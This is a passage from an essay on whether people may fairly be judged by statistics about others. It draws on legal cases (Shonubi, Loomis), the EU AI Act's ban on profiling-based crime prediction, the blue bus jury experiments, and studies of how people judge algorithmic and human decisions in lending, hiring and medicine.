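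The insurer would also have far more evidence of Tom's choices, which Eidelson wants decision-makers to consider. But it might start to treat his future choices as already made. If it suspended his cover every Friday afternoon because it expected him to drink that night, he could fairly complain that he hadn't yet decided whether to drink.

The philosopher Antony Duff, whom Jorgensen quotes, takes a stricter view of criminal law. He argues that even if we think someone is very likely to turn to crime, we must respect that person's autonomy by not calling them dangerous until their own criminal conduct has shown that they are. On Duff's view, better data would not justify the label if the person had not committed a crime.

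Jorgensen worries mainly that such systems find patterns nobody expected. If the program finds that people who charge their phones after midnight have more accidents, a harmless habit counts against Tom after the fact, and he had no chance to avoid it. Underwood's warning about private behaviour applies too. Hinsch adds that these programs can single out people by many obscure characteristics that they may not know they have or share with anyone. It is hard for people to protest together if they don't know what they have in common.

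### What courts and legislators have decided

#### Heroin on seven other trips

American courts found that Charles Shonubi had smuggled heroin into the United States on eight trips, but officers had weighed only the 427.4 grams he was carrying on the last one. The length of his sentence depended on the total weight. The sentencing judge multiplied 427.4 by eight, and an appeals court sent the case back because it wanted specific evidence. Prosecutors then produced statistics on how much heroin officers had found on other smugglers who used the same method and the same airport. In a 1997 ruling that Jorgensen discusses, the appeals court rejected these too, because they related to drug trafficking generally "and not to Shonubi specifically".

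The court also rejected multiplying the amount from one trip by eight, although that calculation used only Shonubi's own record. It wanted evidence of what he had carried on the other seven trips, because he was going to prison for it. The decision therefore does not simply support judging people by their own record.

#### State v. Loomis

Judges have no direct evidence of whether an offender will commit another crime, so some consult risk scores such as COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court agreed with the defendant that COMPAS identifies groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk individual. It also cited official guidance that an offender who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision can score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offence.

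The court still allowed judges to consider the scores, as long as they also consider other information and do not let a score determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Reports that include a score must include a warning to judges about its limitations, including its reliance on group data. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, which the trial judge said would have been the same without the score. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

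Loomis also objected that COMPAS uses sex as a factor. The court answered that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a program that ignored sex would be less accurate. Lippert-Rasmussen's definition supports this answer, but Jorgensen's conditions rule out using sex because Loomis could not choose his.

The court's compromise is hard to apply. If a score never changes a sentence, judges gain nothing by reading it. If it sometimes makes the difference between probation and prison, it has determined the outcome for those defendants, whatever else the judge considered. Jorgensen also warns that if a high score is enough for a harsh decision but judges can still be harsh without one, the program's errors add to the judges' own.

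#### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

The EU's AI Act goes further. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) has prohibited using an AI system to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban does not cover systems that help a human assess whether someone was involved in a criminal activity, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the activity.

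Recital 42, which explains the rule, connects it to the presumption of innocence. People in the EU should "always be judged on their actual behaviour", never on behaviour that an AI system predicts solely from things like their nationality, place of birth, number of children, level of debt or type of car. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines give the example of police who try to predict terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status alone.

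Under this rule, the police need a fact that connects Tom to a crime, and a fact from his own record doesn't necessarily do that. The rule groups place of birth, which nobody chooses, with cars, which people do choose, and debts, which usually result from something they did. The Act also borrows its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's reliability or behaviour. A program that studied only what Tom himself had done could therefore be profiling him.

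The word "solely" limits the ban considerably. The Act lists systems that assess past criminal behaviour, or that predict reoffending from more than a profile, as high-risk rather than prohibited. A score like the one in Loomis's case, which draws on an offender's criminal history, would probably be high-risk. This fits the recital's reasoning, since the presumption of innocence no longer applies to a crime once a court has convicted someone of it. But it doesn't settle Jorgensen's question about how far other people's reoffending should count, at sentencing, against a person whose guilt nobody disputes.

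The ban also applies only to crime. Under the Act, credit scoring is high-risk but lawful, so a bank may use Nadia's level of debt to predict that she will default, but the police may not use it alone to predict that she will steal.

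## Whether people hold human deciders to the same standard

The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles applies only to AI systems. A detective who suspects a man of theft because of his debts and his car doesn't break it, even though the detective is judging him by what other people with debts and similar cars have done. People who object to comparison with others should object to the detective as much as to a program that does the same, but people who object only to machines need not. If a survey asks only about computer programs, the answers don't show which objection people have. Experiments are more useful when they leave machines out or attribute the same decision to both a machine and a person.

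### The blue bus case

The Blue Bus Company puzzle, which Schauer used to argue that all evidence rests on generalisations, is based on a real lawsuit. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945), a woman sued a bus company over an accident on Main Street. She couldn't identify the bus, but the defendant was the only company with a franchise to run a bus line there. The Massachusetts court thought the "mathematical chances" might favour her somewhat, but it wanted better evidence.

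In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested the puzzle in an experiment. Mock jurors read that Mrs. Prob was walking her dog along a county road when a bus swerved and killed the dog. Two companies, Blue Bus and Grey Bus, used the road, but Mrs. Prob was colour-blind and could not tell which company's bus it was. She sued Blue Bus. Each group of jurors read different evidence, but each version made it 80 percent likely that a Blue Bus vehicle had killed the dog.

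*The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reprints two versions. In one, an investigator compared the tyre tracks on the dog with ten buses from each company. The tracks matched eight of Blue Bus's buses and two of Grey Bus's, so eight of the ten matching buses were Blue. In the other, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes' drive away had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident. His entries were correct 80 percent of the time. If 50 blue buses and 50 grey ones passed him, he would record 40 of the blue ones and 10 of the grey ones as blue, so four out of five "blue bus" entries would be right.

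In a civil case, a probability above 50 percent is supposed to be enough to find a defendant liable. Jurors who had the attendant's log and jurors who had only statistics both put the probability that Blue Bus was responsible at about 80 percent. Those with the log were far more likely to find the company liable, while most of those with only the statistics refused to. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, named this the Wells effect and studied it in three further experiments.

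The jurors thought the company was probably responsible, but they would not hold it responsible on the basis of facts about buses in general. They had understood the figures and the case involved no computers, so neither a failure to grasp statistics nor a dislike of computers can explain their verdicts.

Their reluctance may not fully apply to lending. A jury decides who did something in the past and holds that party responsible, while Nadia's bank predicts what she will do and doesn't accuse her of anything. Her case is closer to Charles Shonubi's, in which the appeals court wanted evidence about his own seven earlier trips.

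### Why the statistics were not enough

Wells thought that jurors ask whether the evidence would have to be wrong if the defendant were innocent. For example, if a grey bus killed the dog, the attendant's log was probably wrong, but the tyre-track figures are still right. A juror can therefore accept those figures and still clear the defendant company. Tripp reports that Niedermeier and colleagues tested this theory and found it wrong.

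Their own results best supported a different explanation, that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine how the defendant might be innocent. Two Grey buses match the tracks, so jurors can easily picture one of them on the road. The researchers varied how completely the tracks matched to make this harder or easier to imagine, but measures of what jurors had imagined accounted for only part of the difference in verdicts.

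Five later experiments by other researchers reproduced the Wells effect and found that some factors change the verdict without changing the probability. Tripp tested whether jurors reach the verdict by careful thought or by instinct. She asked 152 psychology students to remember a sequence of either two or seven colours while they judged the case, since the longer sequence should leave less attention for careful thought. She tentatively concluded that verdicts depend on careful thought, which would make the reluctance more than a gut reaction. But her sample was too small to establish much, given how many versions of the case it was spread over.

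#### Thomson's answer

The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed that people want evidence with the right causal connection to the event. In Thomson (1986), *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, a weaving taxi forces Mrs. Smith off the road at night, and Red Cab owns six of every ten taxis in town. That makes it 60 percent likely that Red Cab is to blame, but its share of the taxis neither helped cause the accident nor resulted from it.

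Thomson describes three kinds of evidence that would have the right connection:

- **An effect of the fact:** a witness says the taxi looked red, which its being red would explain.
- **A cause of the fact:** Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, and it turned into a drunken brawl.
- **A common cause:** a red taxi hit a parked car four blocks further on, and its driver seemed drunk. Drunkenness would explain both accidents.

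Statistics can also qualify. If the racial makeup of a company's workforce differs sharply from that of the local population, intent to discriminate could explain both that difference and the rejection of a particular applicant.

Thomson could reply that Wells's tyre tracks are evidence only that a bus with those tyres killed the dog. The tracks may look like a counterexample because the bus that hit the dog left them, but identifying it as a Blue Bus vehicle still depends on how many buses with those tyres each company owns. Thomson says much the same about Mrs. Smith, whose testimony is causally connected evidence that a taxi caused the accident but not that a red one did.

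On this account, Nadia's missed payments are the third kind of evidence, because a tight budget could explain both why she missed them and why she might default. The default rate in her street usually has no such connection with what she will do. Thomson was writing about trials, but her distinction fits many people's preference for a person's own record better than the idea that using the record involves no generalisation. The fit is imperfect because some facts that nobody chooses are also causes. For example, being 19 can make a driver less experienced, and people who want Tom's insurer to ignore his age presumably know this.

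In two experiments with 799 participants, people relied heavily on a stereotype when they had a clear causal reason to believe it. When the researchers weakened that reason, participants made more use of base rates. These results support Thomson's account as a description of how people think, but a stereotype with a plausible causal story may still be less accurate than the base rate.

Thomson admits it is "very hard" to say why causal evidence should make people more willing to blame someone. The reason can't be that such evidence always makes guilt more probable. In another of her examples, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson independently fires five. One pellet kills him, and nobody can tell whose it was, so Tice is 95 percent likely to be the killer. In a survey Thomson cites, more than two-thirds of judges thought a probability of 95 percent or less was enough to prove guilt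 beyond reasonable doubt. Yet she expects her readers to feel uneasy about convicting Tice of murder.

#### Doubts about the distinction

An article on Oxford University Press's blog suggests that the difference lies in whether a mistake would need explaining. If someone believes a bus was blue because 90 percent of local buses are, and it wasn't, they were just unlucky. If a witness says the bus was blue and it wasn't, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie.

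Shaviro, in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, considers the less flattering explanation that statistics may only make the risk of error more obvious. If 24 of 25 prisoners in a yard attacked a guard, and a court convicts one of the 25 on that basis alone, everyone can see the 4 percent chance that he is innocent. An eyewitness may be wrong more often than that, but nobody can say exactly how often. The same might be true of lending. Nadia's bank can state how often people with her score default, while a loan officer who dislikes her manner probably has no idea how often such impressions are wrong.

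*Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law review article, goes further and argues that statistics alone should be enough for a criminal conviction or a civil judgment. Wells's jurors disagreed. Their reaction doesn't settle whether they were right, but it does show that people object to relying on statistics alone even when humans make the entire decision.

### Condemning a judgement and then making it

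Jurors in the bus case had to decide for themselves what to do with a statistic. In *People Make the Same Bayesian Judgment They Criticize in Others*, Cao, Kleiman-Weiner and Banaji (2018) also asked what people think of someone else who uses one. In the first of their five main studies, 199 Mechanical Turk workers read that a man and a woman had each performed surgery. They then read that "person X" thought the man was more likely to be a doctor.

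Person X was right about the probabilities. About two-thirds of American doctors are men, and nurses perform some minor surgery, so performing it doesn't prove that either the man or the woman is a doctor. But the two had done the same thing, so Person X could distinguish between them only by what other men and women do for a living.

Ninety-three percent of participants said the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors. They rated person X's statement as unfair, unjust, inaccurate and unintelligent, with an average of 2.28 on a scale from 1 to 7. In another study, 402 people each received 30 cents and could give some of it to person X. They gave an average of 10 cents when person X said the man and the woman were equally likely to be the doctor, and 4 cents when person X favoured the man.

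#### Their own estimates

The researchers then asked other participants for their own probabilities. These participants imagined a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse, and estimated the chance that each was the doctor. Some then learned that the man had performed surgery, and others learned that the woman had.

Suppose a participant starts by giving the man a 70 percent chance of being a doctor and thinks that doctors are four times as likely as nurses to perform surgery. Under Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, learning that the man has operated should multiply his odds by four, from 70 to 30 to 280 to 30, or about 90 percent. Because the woman starts at 30 percent, the same evidence should raise her odds to only 120 to 70, or about 63 percent.

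Participants' estimates followed this pattern, though the gap was smaller. On average, they gave the man an 86.4 percent chance of being the doctor after he had performed surgery, and the woman 78 percent after she had.

In the last study, 348 people did both tasks. They first judged how likely it was that someone who had spoken to air traffic control during a flight was the pilot, and on average put the chance at 89.7 percent for a man and 67.8 percent for a woman. Later they read about person X and the surgery. Seventy-nine percent said that the man and the woman were equally likely to be doctors, and the average rating of person X was again below the midpoint. Even those who gave person X the lowest possible ratings had thought the man more likely to be the pilot.

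The researchers offer a more charitable explanation than hypocrisy. Both a sexist and a careful statistician might say what person X said, and participants may have thought a sexist was more likely to say it. If so, they were condemning person X's probable motive rather than the calculation. The design may also have made the inconsistency easy to miss, because each participant learned what one person had done and revised the estimate for that case alone, whereas person X compared a man and a woman aloud.

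Participants seem to have objected only to particular uses of group statistics, much as respondents in the surveys about sentencing accepted age more readily than race. When 604 other participants read about a man and a woman who had carved up a pig, put out a fire or poured concrete, at least a third agreed that the man was more likely to do it for a living. Their ratings of person X were close to neutral. Base rates can't fully explain the difference, because men make up a similar share of butchers and doctors. The researchers suggest that people may care more about equal treatment in high-status professions.

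#### When the person's own facts should settle the matter

Human deciders may also use group statistics when they have no reason to. In experiments published in 2017, the same three researchers described a charity that invites people to an event based only on their profession. Doctors are likely to be invited and nurses are not. Once someone knows that a person is a nurse, the person's sex is irrelevant to their chance of an invitation.

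In the first of these experiments, with 399 participants, people nevertheless rated a male nurse's chance of an invitation at 3.70 out of 7 and a female nurse's at 5.58. They rated a male doctor's chance at 6.18 and a female doctor's at 4.36. The error almost disappeared when the researchers stopped mentioning how many men and women were doctors or received invitations, and made it clearer which person each question was about.

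Someone who wants a human to decide her case based on her own facts may therefore be disappointed. The participants knew the one fact that mattered and still let the person's sex affect their answers. However, they were not professional deciders, and a confusing question may have caused part of the error.

#### Allowing for differences between groups

In the hospital study by Tong and colleagues, participants' willingness to accept a gap in accuracy between two races depended partly on how much training data there was for each. They did not clearly prefer to keep the gap when the cancer program did worse for the race with less data. Their preference for keeping it was clearer when the program did worse for the race with more data, since a shortage of data couldn't then explain the difference.

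This suggests that people can allow for a real difference between groups, provided they don't blame it on a flaw in the data. The researchers did not test base rates directly, though. They thought figures on how common cancer was in each group would confuse people, so they used accuracy instead. They also kept only 85 of the 380 people who began the survey. The study can't show how lay people would react if a bank told them that one group defaults more often than another.

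### The same decision from a person and from a machine

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, tested whether people judge the same predictions less favorably when they are attributed to a machine. Working at the University of Toronto, they showed 179 American Mechanical Turk workers the profiles of ten loan applicants, including their credit history, job and income commitments. Each profile came with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. About half the participants read that a "credit analyst" had made the predictions, and the rest read that a "statistical model" had. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

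Every participant saw the predictor make four mistakes, all of them predictions of default for people who repaid. In one version, two of those four people were women. In the other, all four were women, so the predictor was wrong about every woman who repaid and about none of the men.

| What participants rated at the end | Model compared with analyst, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.27 |
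| Fairness | −0.33 |
| How well they understood the predictions | −0.41 |
| Whether their own bank should use the predictor | −0.53 |

The differences are modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.33 means that about 63 percent of people who saw the analyst label rated the predictions fairer than the average person who saw the model label did. The label alone must have caused the gap, because the predictions and the applicant information were the same for both groups.

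Participants rated the model and the analyst about equally until they saw the first mistake. They then lowered both ratings, the model's more than the analyst's. Mistakes that affected only women widened the gap further, while evenly spread mistakes had no significant effect on it. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst about as highly as an unbiased model.

Participants typically judged only about two applicants before the first mistake, which is too few to detect a small difference, so people may object to a model even before it errs. Still, the pattern fits the idea that people forgive a person more readily than a machine. The researchers could classify 44 people's comments on the analyst. Eleven of these people praised the analyst, including two who had seen the version biased against women. Only two of 34 praised the model. But complaints about poor predictions made up a larger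 share of the comments on the analyst than of those on the model.

Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, found a similar penalty in a RAND survey experiment about decisions on employment and unemployment. Americans were more likely to see an algorithm's decisions as unfair, error-prone and opaque than otherwise identical human decisions, but not consistently more likely to see them as biased. Non-Hispanic white respondents penalised algorithms for unfairness more heavily than other respondents. The other respondents may have had less reason to prefer human deciders because they expected worse treatment from them, but the survey doesn't establish this.

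#### The patient who thinks she is different

Medical experiments offer a possible reason for the penalty. In studies published in 2019, researchers offered more than 200 business students a free stress assessment. About 40 percent signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, compared with about 26 percent when a computer would, although both had the same record of accuracy. In further studies, people were willing to pay less for automated care and were less sensitive to differences in how well providers performed.

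The researchers traced this to what they called *uniqueness neglect*, the worry that a machine will overlook what is unusual about a patient. People who saw themselves as more unusual resisted medical AI more. The resistance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, or when the AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

This is close to MP's complaint in the British interviews. But the resistance also disappeared when participants were thinking about somebody else's care. MP was talking about a stranger in a story, as were nearly all the participants in the research on loans and bail. If the medical finding applies to lending, worry about one's own uniqueness can't explain what those participants said, and actual loan applicants may object more strongly than the survey participants did.

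Two other psychologists reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the human and the AI had performed equally well in the past. When they knew that the AI did better, they clearly preferred the AI. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never claimed people always reject medical AI, and that patients weigh their dislike of it against cost and performance. Many people, then, prefer a human but will accept an AI for a better result. However, a patient usually wants an accurate diagnosis as much as the doctor does, whereas a borrower whom an accurate program would refuse gains nothing from its accuracy.

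#### Hiring and missing context

David Newman, Nathanael Fast and Derek Harmon reported four laboratory experiments with 798 people and a field experiment with 1,654 people in an organisation in 2020. Participants thought a personnel decision was less fair when an algorithm made it than when a person did. They assumed that the algorithm had reduced the employee to numbers and left out qualities and context that a manager would have noticed, so they thought its decision was based on less accurate information.

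This resembles UT's complaint about reducing a human being to a percentage. It is partly a factual belief, and may well be true in a particular company. A program that scores sales figures has no record that one saleswoman spent the spring training her colleagues. But participants assumed the human had extra knowledge, though they hadn't been told so. Managers may not have that knowledge or may use it badly, like most of the bail judges who overrode an algorithm.

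### Separating the machine from the statistics

Participants who see a predictor called a "statistical model" learn that a machine made the prediction, and they may infer that it compared the applicant with other borrowers. "Credit analyst" suggests a person who reads the file. Participants in the Toronto study could have been reacting to either difference, so they may have penalized the model for comparing the applicant with others rather than for being a machine.

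Niedermeier and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of a machine from the effect of a statistic in the bus case. In one version, a computer program gave a conclusion about whether Blue Bus was responsible. According to Tripp, jurors accepted the program's conclusion as readily as a human witness's. Replacing the witness with a bare statistic, however, made a large difference. But the program only gave evidence, and the jurors still made the decision. Similarly, in the medical studies, people stopped resisting AI when a doctor had the final say.

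Person X is the opposite case, a human who relied on group statistics without a machine. Participants condemned person X for the judgment about the doctor but not for the one about the butcher. Dislike of machines therefore can't fully explain the objection to comparison with others. Dislike of comparison can't fully explain the penalty against algorithms either, because the hiring and medical experiments suggest that people also believe machines miss what is particular about a person. These experiments can't show which matters more, since they used different tasks and scales, and none tested both kinds of decider with both kinds of evidence. Such a test would have to include a loan officer who openly looks up what happened to 800 similar borrowers, and a program that considers an applicant's history and her explanation for it.

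The second of these is now plausible. A language model could ask Nadia why she missed two payments, hear that her employer had paid her late, and ask whether she still works there. None of the deciders in these experiments talked with the applicant like this. If people mainly worry that machines ignore context, they should find a refusal after such a conversation fairer than one from a model that reads only the form. If they want a person to take responsibility for the decision, the conversation may not help much. It also wouldn't satisfy MP, since the bank would still be comparing Nadia with other borrowers.
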